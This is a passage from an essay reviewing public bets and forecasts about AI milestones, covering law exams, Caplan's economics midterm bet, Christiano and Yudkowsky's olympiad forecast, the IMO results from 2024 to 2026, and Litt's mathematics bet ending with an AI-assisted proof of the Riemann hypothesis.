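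They had also called for studies of professionals using AI in their jobs. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published a similar study, but of law students. They randomly assigned the students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a tool called Vincent AI that looks up legal sources, or without AI. Both systems improved the quality of the work, and the significant gains in productivity ranged from 34% to 140%. An earlier trial with GPT-4 had found that people worked faster but not consistently better. Students who used o1-preview introduced some invented material, while those who used Vincent AI introduced about as much as students working alone.

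So the press release overstated the case for GPT-4, but sceptics who expected such models to have little practical use were wrong too. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, and the bar exam is no longer much of a challenge for the best of them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes an attempt to train much smaller models for the multiple-choice part.

### Caplan's bet with Barnett

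Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has a long record of winning bets against predictions he considers exaggerated. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he looked for another. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria". Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, agreed to bet against him on these terms:

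- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan will grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six.
- The stake is $500. Barnett paid his share in advance, and the terms already allow for expected inflation.
- If Barnett considers an exam flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept. The arbiter can replace the exam with Caplan's next most recent one.
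- If the arbiter excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.
- If death or incapacity prevents either man from carrying out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

Caplan is thus the examiner in his own bet. The arbiter can throw out an exam but can't raise a grade.

GPT-4 retook the same midterm three months after the bet. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. His scale gives an A for 60. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded a separate attempt and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

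The individual marks partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. GPT-4 earned full marks on two questions about what particular economists had written. Its lowest mark, 3 out of 10, was on a basic application of supply and demand, which asked whether mechanics' wages rise when the government restricts the number of mechanics without improving their work.

Caplan first suspected that his own blog post had leaked into the training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him it had not. He then gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. It scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class, and earned full marks on a question that required a calculation. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to doubting Thomas.

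Other exams gave very different results. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economist at the University of Rochester gave the model 4 points out of 90 on questions from a second-year course. The A from Caplan was therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could do well on his exams, but much weaker evidence that it had mastered undergraduate economics.

### What Caplan conceded and what he kept

Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He said he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams were a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10–15%, which gives Barnett 85–90%, roughly the reverse of the earlier odds.

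That is a very large update, with a Bayes factor of about 45 to 75. The calculation is rough because an AI that gets an A on one exam is more likely to get one on the next, and because Caplan described his expectations only after he saw the result. But there is reason to believe his account, because it makes his earlier view look worse, unlike the flattering memories of Tetlock's experts.

He did not concede the bet, because he might still win by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. The terms allowed him to wait, since they required five As and the AI had earned only one.

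Caplan also kept his doubts about AI's economic effects. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out his second bet with Barnett, in which he wagered that the world economy would not grow by more than 30% over its previous peak in any single year before 2043. In April 2026 he wrote that AI had developed "much faster than most people expected" since 2017, and in the same post he announced a new bet that AI would not end the world before 2030.

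Caplan did not move the goalposts. He admitted that his view of the exams had been wrong, and an A in labour economics doesn't imply growth of 30% a year. But in January 2023 he had used ChatGPT's D to support his general scepticism about AI, so the A must count against that scepticism, though he has never said by how much.

The exam bet runs until January 2029. The Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* has listed Caplan's chance of winning it at 7%. That page is about a different bet, which Barnett lost because he expected slower progress than occurred. Caplan's chance may be even lower than 7%, because today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.

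### Ranks and written terms

Caplan alone marked his exams, and a reader complained that he had deducted points for answers that disagreed with his politics. His A was still a better standard for settling an argument than GPT-4's percentile, because he had published his grading scale before GPT-4 took the first exam and could not raise the mark for an A after it scored 73. The bar's pass mark was also fixed in advance, since the states had set it for human candidates long before anyone tested a model.

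Nobody had specified in advance which candidates GPT-4 should be compared with, so OpenAI could place it at the 90th percentile and Martínez at the 48th using the same score. Bommarito and Katz also did not specify in their forecast who would mark the essays. Naming the comparison group and appointing outside graders before the test would have prevented most of the dispute, but it would not have settled what passing the exam implies about the ability to do legal work.

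## Olympiad mathematics: a forecast with its updates written down in advance

Unlike Caplan, Paul Christiano said in advance how much an exam result would change his wider views about AI. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives his probability that a machine would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky's higher one. It also lists what Christiano would believe if a machine did win gold by then.

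Countries have sent teams of school students to the IMO nearly every year since 1959. Each team has up to six members, who work alone with pen and paper. They get four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. They must write full proofs, and experts mark each one from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that even professional mathematicians can fail to solve the hardest ones.

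Roughly the top 8% of contestants get gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the score needed for gold changes with the difficulty of the problems. It was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). A score of 29 is equivalent to four full solutions plus one point, and 35 to five full solutions. A forecast that a machine will win gold is therefore partly a forecast of how well the students will do.

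### The Grand Challenge and the two forecasts

In 2019, researchers in computer-checked mathematics proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that could win gold. To avoid arguments about marking, both the problems and the AI's proofs would be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The AI would have the same time as a student and no internet access, and its developers would have to publish the code before the first day of the contest.

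Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the future of AI in November 2021. Christiano expected its abilities to grow fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was more likely, a rapid rise like the "foom" he had debated with Robin Hanson. They struggled to find a disagreement that could be settled soon, and the olympiad was the best they could find. Yudkowsky also named several developments that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world, but nobody could check those for a long time.

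Yudkowsky and Christiano both made forecasts but staked no money on them. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that a machine would meet the Grand Challenge by the end of 2025. When he noticed the rule about publishing the code, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to cover only whether the technical capability would exist. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on an 8% chance of a gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

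Christiano believed more firmly that machines would fail on the hardest problems, especially odd ones that resemble no standard exercise. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and he wrote a rule for choosing that problem in advance. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Otherwise it would be problem 6. Long mechanical calculation can solve geometry and some algebra problems, while combinatorics tends to need less background knowledge and more invention.

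He thought a machine was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem because it had four attempts, and in one of those years the other problems might happen to suit it. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave the 2015 olympiad as an example. The commenter thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points on it without coming close to solving the combinatorics problem at the end.

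### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano expected a gold medal to raise his probability of powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that transforms the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. His numbers also imply how far the absence of a gold would lower these probabilities, though he did not state this.

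| Hypothesis | February 2022 | After a gold | After no gold (implied) | Bayes factor of a gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 2.3 |

The odds of powerful AI go from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3, so they double. The odds of a hard takeoff go from 3 to 7 up to even, which multiplies them by 7/3, or about 2.3. The fourth column follows from the rule that expected movement is zero. If x is the probability of powerful AI after no gold, then

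25% = 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x

and x is about 23.7%. Four years without a gold should have cost the hypothesis a little over one percentage point. That is small, but it is correct for someone who was 92% sure there would be no gold. The numbers also imply that Christiano gave a gold a 12.8% chance if powerful AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't.

He separately worked out how much credit each forecaster should get. A forecaster gains one bit on another by giving twice as much probability to what actually happens. A gold would gain Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit, and no gold would gain Christiano log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 1/8 of a bit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano first included this as a recommendation, but moved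 it to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither man had studied the question closely enough to deserve such a large shift.

Christiano urged Yudkowsky to publish a higher number if he believed one, because both would then have more at stake. At 30%, Yudkowsky could have gained 1.9 bits or lost 0.4. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as a flat 16%.

Unusually, Christiano's list also includes what would not count. A bronze or silver medal would not change his views, since he gave that a chance of perhaps 20% and did not find it surprising. A gold in some years but not all, without the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction but less far. Even from a clear gold, he would learn little about the deep nature of intelligence or about whether trends can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. He would also learn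 little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one. These exclusions limited both what Yudkowsky could claim after a win and what Christiano could deny.

### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days, so they would have missed the Grand Challenge's time limit even if they had scored another point.

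AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no student did. This did not refute Christiano's 4% forecast. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under his rule the forecast applied to problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. By Epoch AI's account, AlphaProof solved problem 6 by applying the given property repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof, where a person would have built up general facts about the function. Christiano had designed the rule to exclude problems that a machine could solve this way.

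His exclusion of silver medals is harder to defend. In early 2022 machines were nowhere near a silver-medal score, and a score of 28 points must be some evidence about the same things as a score of 29. A list with a separate entry for each number of solved problems would have captured this. But with the simple cut-off, the two men didn't have to argue about how much a silver medal should count when the system was slow and had human translators.

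### Gold in 2025

A year later OpenAI and DeepMind each announced a score of 35, exactly the gold threshold. Both used experimental language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and scored zero on problem 6. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the students, without internet access or other tools. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the models, five of them with perfect scores.

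DeepMind arranged for IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, to mark its proofs, while OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists to mark its own. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes both companies' gold medals as unofficial.

Some of the markers objected to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of them, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Normally, coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and consult each other to keep their marks consistent. But both companies published their proofs, and readers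 who worked through some of them judged those complete, so the score itself is in little doubt.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that test conditions can change the result. Students who could not reliably win bronze, he said, might win gold if their team leader gave them several days per problem, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, let all six students work together, submitted only their best attempt, and quietly withdrew the team if every attempt failed. DeepMind's 2024 silver had involved the first two of these changes. The 2025 models kept to the time limit, but DeepMind's explored several approaches in parallel, and nobody outside either company knew how much computing power the models used. Tao declined to comment on any result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest.

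He was right that such results are a poor basis for comparing models with each other or with students. They are more useful for answering Christiano and Yudkowsky's question of whether any AI could do it, since the answer would still be yes if ten other laboratories had failed and kept quiet. Secret human help would change the answer, but two companies had reached the same score separately. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang also got the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems with a published series of prompts, although they gave it problem-specific hints on two of them.

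### How the bet ended

A reader of Christiano's post had opened a Manifold prediction market on the question. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved as "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither company had published its system before the contest, so the golds would not have counted under the Grand Challenge's original rules. Yudkowsky had avoided losing on that technicality by rewording his forecast in 2021.

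Christiano was right about the hardest problem. Problem 6 counted as the hardest under his rule because it was combinatorics, and neither model solved it. This didn't count in his favor against Yudkowsky, who had not given a number for it.

A machine had won gold in one of the four years without solving the hardest problem, so the smaller of Christiano's promised updates applied. If he had otherwise still been at 25%, he should have ended up somewhere between 25% and 40%. He had not said where in that range, although this was the most likely way for him to lose. He had given gold an 8% chance and the hardest problem 4%, so gold without the hardest problem made up at least half of his 8%.

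Neither man posted revised probabilities in the discussion under the forecast. Christiano conceded the forecast there but did not settle what to infer from the result. One commenter wrote that they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about. The delay also makes any later probabilities hard to interpret, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and much else had appeared since February 2022. Christiano could have avoided this by promising to publish new probabilities within, say, a month of the result.

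Christiano's list also did not distinguish between the kinds of system that might win. In 2022 the obvious candidate was a specialised theorem prover, which would have had little use outside mathematics. The winners were built on general language models, which seems a reason to raise the probability of powerful AI by more than a specialised winner would justify. It is less clear that their success makes a hard takeoff more likely. Christiano had reasoned that a gold would suggest progress depends more on engineering effort than on steady growth in the size of models, but by 2025 the leading companies were investing heavily in both.

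### Surprise in 2022 and surprise in June 2025

How surprising the gold was depends on when the forecast was made. In 2022 Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%, and forecasters with top records in earlier tournaments gave it a lower chance than either. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad project, recalled that in 2021 he predicted AI would score only 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a collection of much easier problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

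Shortly before the 2025 contest, Manifold's market put the probability of a gold at roughly 40%. Someone who had kept Christiano's 2022 numbers and updated only on how likely a gold was should then have put the probability of powerful AI by 2040 at 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 23.7%, or about 30%. The gold would then have raised it to 40%. About a third of the total rise since 2022 should therefore have happened before the contest, as earlier results made a gold more likely.

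This person could truthfully say in July 2025 that the gold had moved them by only ten points, because they had already made a larger update. Someone still at 25% on the eve of the contest could not justify so small an update by saying they had seen it coming.

Greg Burnham's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that even the remaining surprise should be small. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates problems in steps of five. A medium problem is rated 25, a hard one 40 and a "brutal" one 50.

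| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Result for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The exam had five problems rated 25 or below and one rated 50, with nothing between medium and very hard. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time had reached 50. DeepMind had already announced in May that a version of its model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The gold medals showed that language models could solve problems rated up to 25, which people already knew, but not one rated 50, which hardly anyone had expected them to solve.

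Burnham also read the proofs for signs of invention. Problem 1 asks how many lines of a certain kind can appear in a set of n lines that covers a triangle of points. The key for a person is to see that once n is at least four, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, so it's enough to study n = 3. Chen states this reduction in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Problem 3 gives a rule about which numbers divide which, and a solver can eventually solve it by substituting particular values, especially primes. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leaves exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025-by-2025 grid. The answer is much smaller than the obvious guess of 4,048, and Burnham infers from the marks that no language model even found it.

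The ratings are strong evidence that the gold revealed no new kind of ability. But before the contest, Burnham had given a language model a 60% chance of solving three problems and only a 5% chance of either solving problem 3 or 6 or producing a qualitatively creative solution. Two models then solved problem 3. His later essay doesn't mention the 5%, though it explains that solving problem 3 meant less than he had expected because that problem is normally hard and this one was of medium difficulty.

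Burnham had warned before the contest that medals were "a fickle metric" and that people would have to look at the problems themselves, so this was not an excuse made up afterwards. His error was to use a problem's number as a measure of its difficulty, even though he had already seen why medal colour was a bad measure. The forecast was still wrong, and by more than the essay's title suggests.

The essay may also undervalue reliability, the one advance it recognises. The models had a single submission for each problem and left no logical gap in five proofs. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions to avoid contamination, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best publicly available model it had tested at the time, averaged about 13 points out of 42 on the same exam. Burnham replies that this model could sometimes solve the medium problems when the testers let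 it choose among many attempts. But a model whose proofs are right one time in four is of limited use to someone who can't tell which proofs are right. Going from occasional success to five correct proofs in a row is a large gain, even if none of the proofs was new in kind.

### Marcus and Davis on the gold

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis responded within days. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, they called the results "awfully impressive" and accepted that there had been significant progress since 2024, but they objected to the inferences people drew. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had suggested that the gold might come to look like a moon landing. Marcus and Davis called that comparison preposterous, since the result was a tie for 27th place in a school contest.

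The placing is accurate but understates the result, because everyone in that tie won gold. Their better argument was about whether the techniques were general. OpenAI had said its techniques were, but neither company had explained why its model did so much better than earlier ones, so outsiders had no good reason to assume that the gains would carry over to other kinds of problem. They pointed out that OpenAI's proofs read like someone muttering at a blackboard, unlike the smooth prose of other language models, and that its answer to the geometry problem ran to more than 300 lines of algebra. They thought this suggested that OpenAI's model was not a standard language model and might not be as widely useful as one.

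Marcus and Davis then listed what they wanted to know, including whether the systems worked on other mathematical and scientific problems, what each solution cost, and whether the models had given up on problem 6 or invented an answer. OpenAI said its model had recognised that it had no correct solution to that problem. Marcus and Davis conceded the result and named evidence that could settle the open questions, which is more than the designers of the Winograd challenge did after systems beat it. However, they did not say how much any answer would change their views.

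Marcus and Davis were much less careful about research mathematics. Before the contest, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis dismissed this as "pure fantasy", on the grounds that AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the gold immensely impressive, was also cautious, writing that it obviously did not put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon. Marcus and Davis argued that the skills the olympiad tests are far from the most important ones in original research, and Litt pointed out that its problems take hours while research takes months or years. Both points are sensible, but they don't show how long AI will take to progress from olympiad problems to research, and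 "pure fantasy" left almost no room for rapid progress. By the following year, AI systems were proving well-known open conjectures.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, AI systems solved all six problems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored a perfect 42. AFP reported that Huawei had announced the same score for its system, Celia. Only seven of the 666 students earned that score.

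The rules were stricter than in 2025. According to RedNote, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a fixed time, could not intervene while the model worked, and sent the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. These scores can therefore more fairly be described as officially marked than OpenAI's gold could, although the systems were not contestants and could not win medals. In separate, unofficial runs, an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42.

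The best announced AI scores for the three years are 28, 35 and 42. The equal seven-point gains are partly a coincidence, since the systems, time limits and exams all differed, and *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, calls a precise comparison between years essentially impossible. Still, a silver, a gold and a perfect score in successive years look more like a fast climb than a sudden jump, which is a reason for someone with Christiano's 2022 views to stop well short of a 50% probability of a hard takeoff.

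The 2026 exam also filled the gap that had made the previous one uninformative. On the British team, only Alex Chui, who had a perfect score, solved problem 3 or problem 6, and none of the other five members got more than one point on either. Christiano had given machines a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025, and they did so a year later.

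## Famous open problems in mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign named in advance

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a strong student can find in an afternoon, while an open problem is one that nobody has solved, in some cases after more than a century of trying. An open problem makes a good milestone because the answer can't have been in a machine's training data. The drawback is that nobody knows how hard the problem is until someone solves it.

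### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was mocking predictions about AI on social media. "When you want to smell a flower it'll smell for you," he wrote. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, offered him a bet. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms:

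- By March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, in 2025.
- The AI must do new research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- It may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper.
- Litt decides whether it has succeeded.

Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning, so Litt was giving AI at most a 25% chance. He thought AI was quite likely to help with such a paper by 2030, but quite unlikely to write one alone.

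Like Caplan, Litt judged his own bet, but he said he would lean toward Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. He explained that the $100,000 was a rough guess at what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper, and that the bet was meant to test whether machines would overtake such mathematicians, so one good paper would not be enough. He made an exception for an AI that autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something".

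One commenter calculated what a win for Besiroglu would imply. The *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each a company could match its annual output for $4 million. The commenter guessed that a hundred times that output would be worth more than all the mathematics people do in a year, and would cost only $400 million. A company could then spend similar sums on AI research, so a win would mean that runaway progress had already begun. The calculation assumes, as Litt had, that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them.

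Litt was cautious after the olympiad golds of July 2025. In the post that Willison (2025) quotes, he listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as obstacles, and said that many of the same things kept AI from doing other jobs. He allowed that some of them might be overcome soon or might have been already. The Riemann proof came sixteen months later. Litt had denied only that it was "clearly on the horizon", which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

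He thought anyone with the models' knowledge would be bound to do very good mathematics, and he was puzzled that the models did so little with it. In an interview for Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* in early 2026, he called it "weird" that AI had not resolved many mildly interesting conjectures, though he added that it was arguably starting to.

In February 2026 Daniel Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," which implies that his probability of losing had risen from at most 25% to more than 50%. In the essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he explained that he had misjudged the models that already existed, and that this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. He still wondered whether a model could invent an important new concept, but he doubted that any part of research was "intrinsically inaccessible" to machines.

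Litt conceded by early August 2026, more than three years before the deadline. No AI had yet written a paper that met the terms, but OpenAI had just announced that its new model Astra had produced ten results on long-standing problems, and Litt expected success very soon. He told Be Giant that the missing abilities had been easier for the models to acquire than he expected, and that some had turned out to be unnecessary because superhuman knowledge could substitute for them. He had also been wrong to think that a model that could write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

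So Litt openly gave up the forecast and revised the inference. If he is right about the sliver, the commenter's $400 million would buy a great deal of one kind of mathematics, but not yet a year of mathematics as a whole. His early concession is limited as evidence because it shows only what he expected, and nobody ever had to test whether a machine met the terms.

### The hypothesis and how it fell

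Prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the count of primes up to n never differs from this rule's prediction by much more than √n. Up to one million, the rule predicts about 78,630 primes and the true number is 78,498, an error of about 130, while the square root of one million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each point where the function equals zero adds a ripple to the distribution of the primes, and the point's real part sets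 the ripple's strength. The hypothesis says that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have a real part of exactly ½, so no ripple comes to dominate the others.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of relevant zeros with real part ½, as the hypothesis requires, from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. By then AI had also proved that every relevant zero has a real part within 3/8 of ½.

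Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on Stepanov's proof of a related hypothesis about objects that behave like polynomials, rather than whole numbers. Stepanov's proof counts how many times a zero repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude instead used a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, with √X links for a sum over the primes up to X.

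Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean and no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes how people tested it. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
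3. Does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof after checks covering all four. Unusually, the resolution criteria and a competent arbiter existed before the milestone. Some people denied the result anyway. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed debunking and the many people who spread it.

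### Was it the milestone named most often?

Yudkowsky responded that the Riemann hypothesis was "the single challenge most often named in advance as a ...". He said that for three decades it had been the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the clearest support. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, a journalist asked a group of mathematicians whether they cared if a human or an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland replied that an AI capable of proving it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. Scientific American printed the exchange in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* in the spring of 2026, before the proof.

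Other early mentions fit Yudkowsky's description less well. Litt treated an autonomous proof as evidence that machines had caught up with top mathematicians, which is a claim about ability rather than danger. Skuse's title, *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, uses the problem as a byword for the hardest thing one could ask of a computer. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the hypothesis. That example surely helped people associate the problem with catastrophe, but Bostrom was illustrating a dangerous goal and did not propose the proof as a test.

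In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who shares Yudkowsky's worries, admits to misremembering a 2019 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. He had planned to cite it as another early mention of the Riemann hypothesis, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander's example was P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The slip is some evidence on the other side, because it shows how easily someone can remember an old reference to a famous hard problem as a reference to the one in the news.

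Nobody seems to have counted, so "most often" is an impression. It is plausible if the hypothesis is compared only with other mathematical problems, but the three decades remain undocumented. More importantly, the people who named the hypothesis as a warning sign didn't say how much a proof would change their minds. Sutherland made his remark casually during a coffee break, and he was talking about an AI that could prove the hypothesis, presumably without an expert's guidance. When the proof arrived, he compiled the code himself and called the result "an historic moment", which doesn't address the danger.

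### The forecasts just before the proof

Few people expected a proof soon. In July 2026 the central estimate on Metaculus for when a human or machine would settle the hypothesis was still in the 2040s, and days before the announcement it was 2035. Häggström reports that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier, but Häggström's link leads to another person's social media post, so Tao's exact words and any conditions he attached are uncertain.

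A median of 2035 implies a very low chance for 2026. If the probability were spread evenly over time, about 1% would fall in the last six weeks of the year. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters on the site don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. Claude did worse, giving a 0.05% chance that an effort like this would succeed within 40 days and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks the biggest mistake was not taking the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

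The experts based their judgments on the lack of promising ideas. In the spring, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that "nothing is happening" with the hypothesis and that he didn't expect that to change. James Maynard of Oxford, whose work with Larry Guth had produced the biggest advance in decades, said he had no good idea how to start. After Claude's failed attempt in August, he saw "no pathway" from its methods to the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. All of this may have been true, but the lack of a known method is weak evidence about methods nobody has tried.

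In August 2026, the Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", at least for now. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result the following month.

A few people did better. In 2024 the founders of the AI company Harmonic discussed a forecast that AI and people working together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029, according to *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. The forecast was right about the collaboration but about three years too late. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog had bet a penny on a resolution by the end of 2027. At dinner on the eve of the announcement, someone asked Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, whether an AI proof was still several years off. He told the questioner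 not to be sure of such things anymore.

### Marcus on the mathematician and the proof checker

Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) says that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months. He infers that artificial general intelligence has not arrived, since such a system would not have needed the mathematician's guidance.

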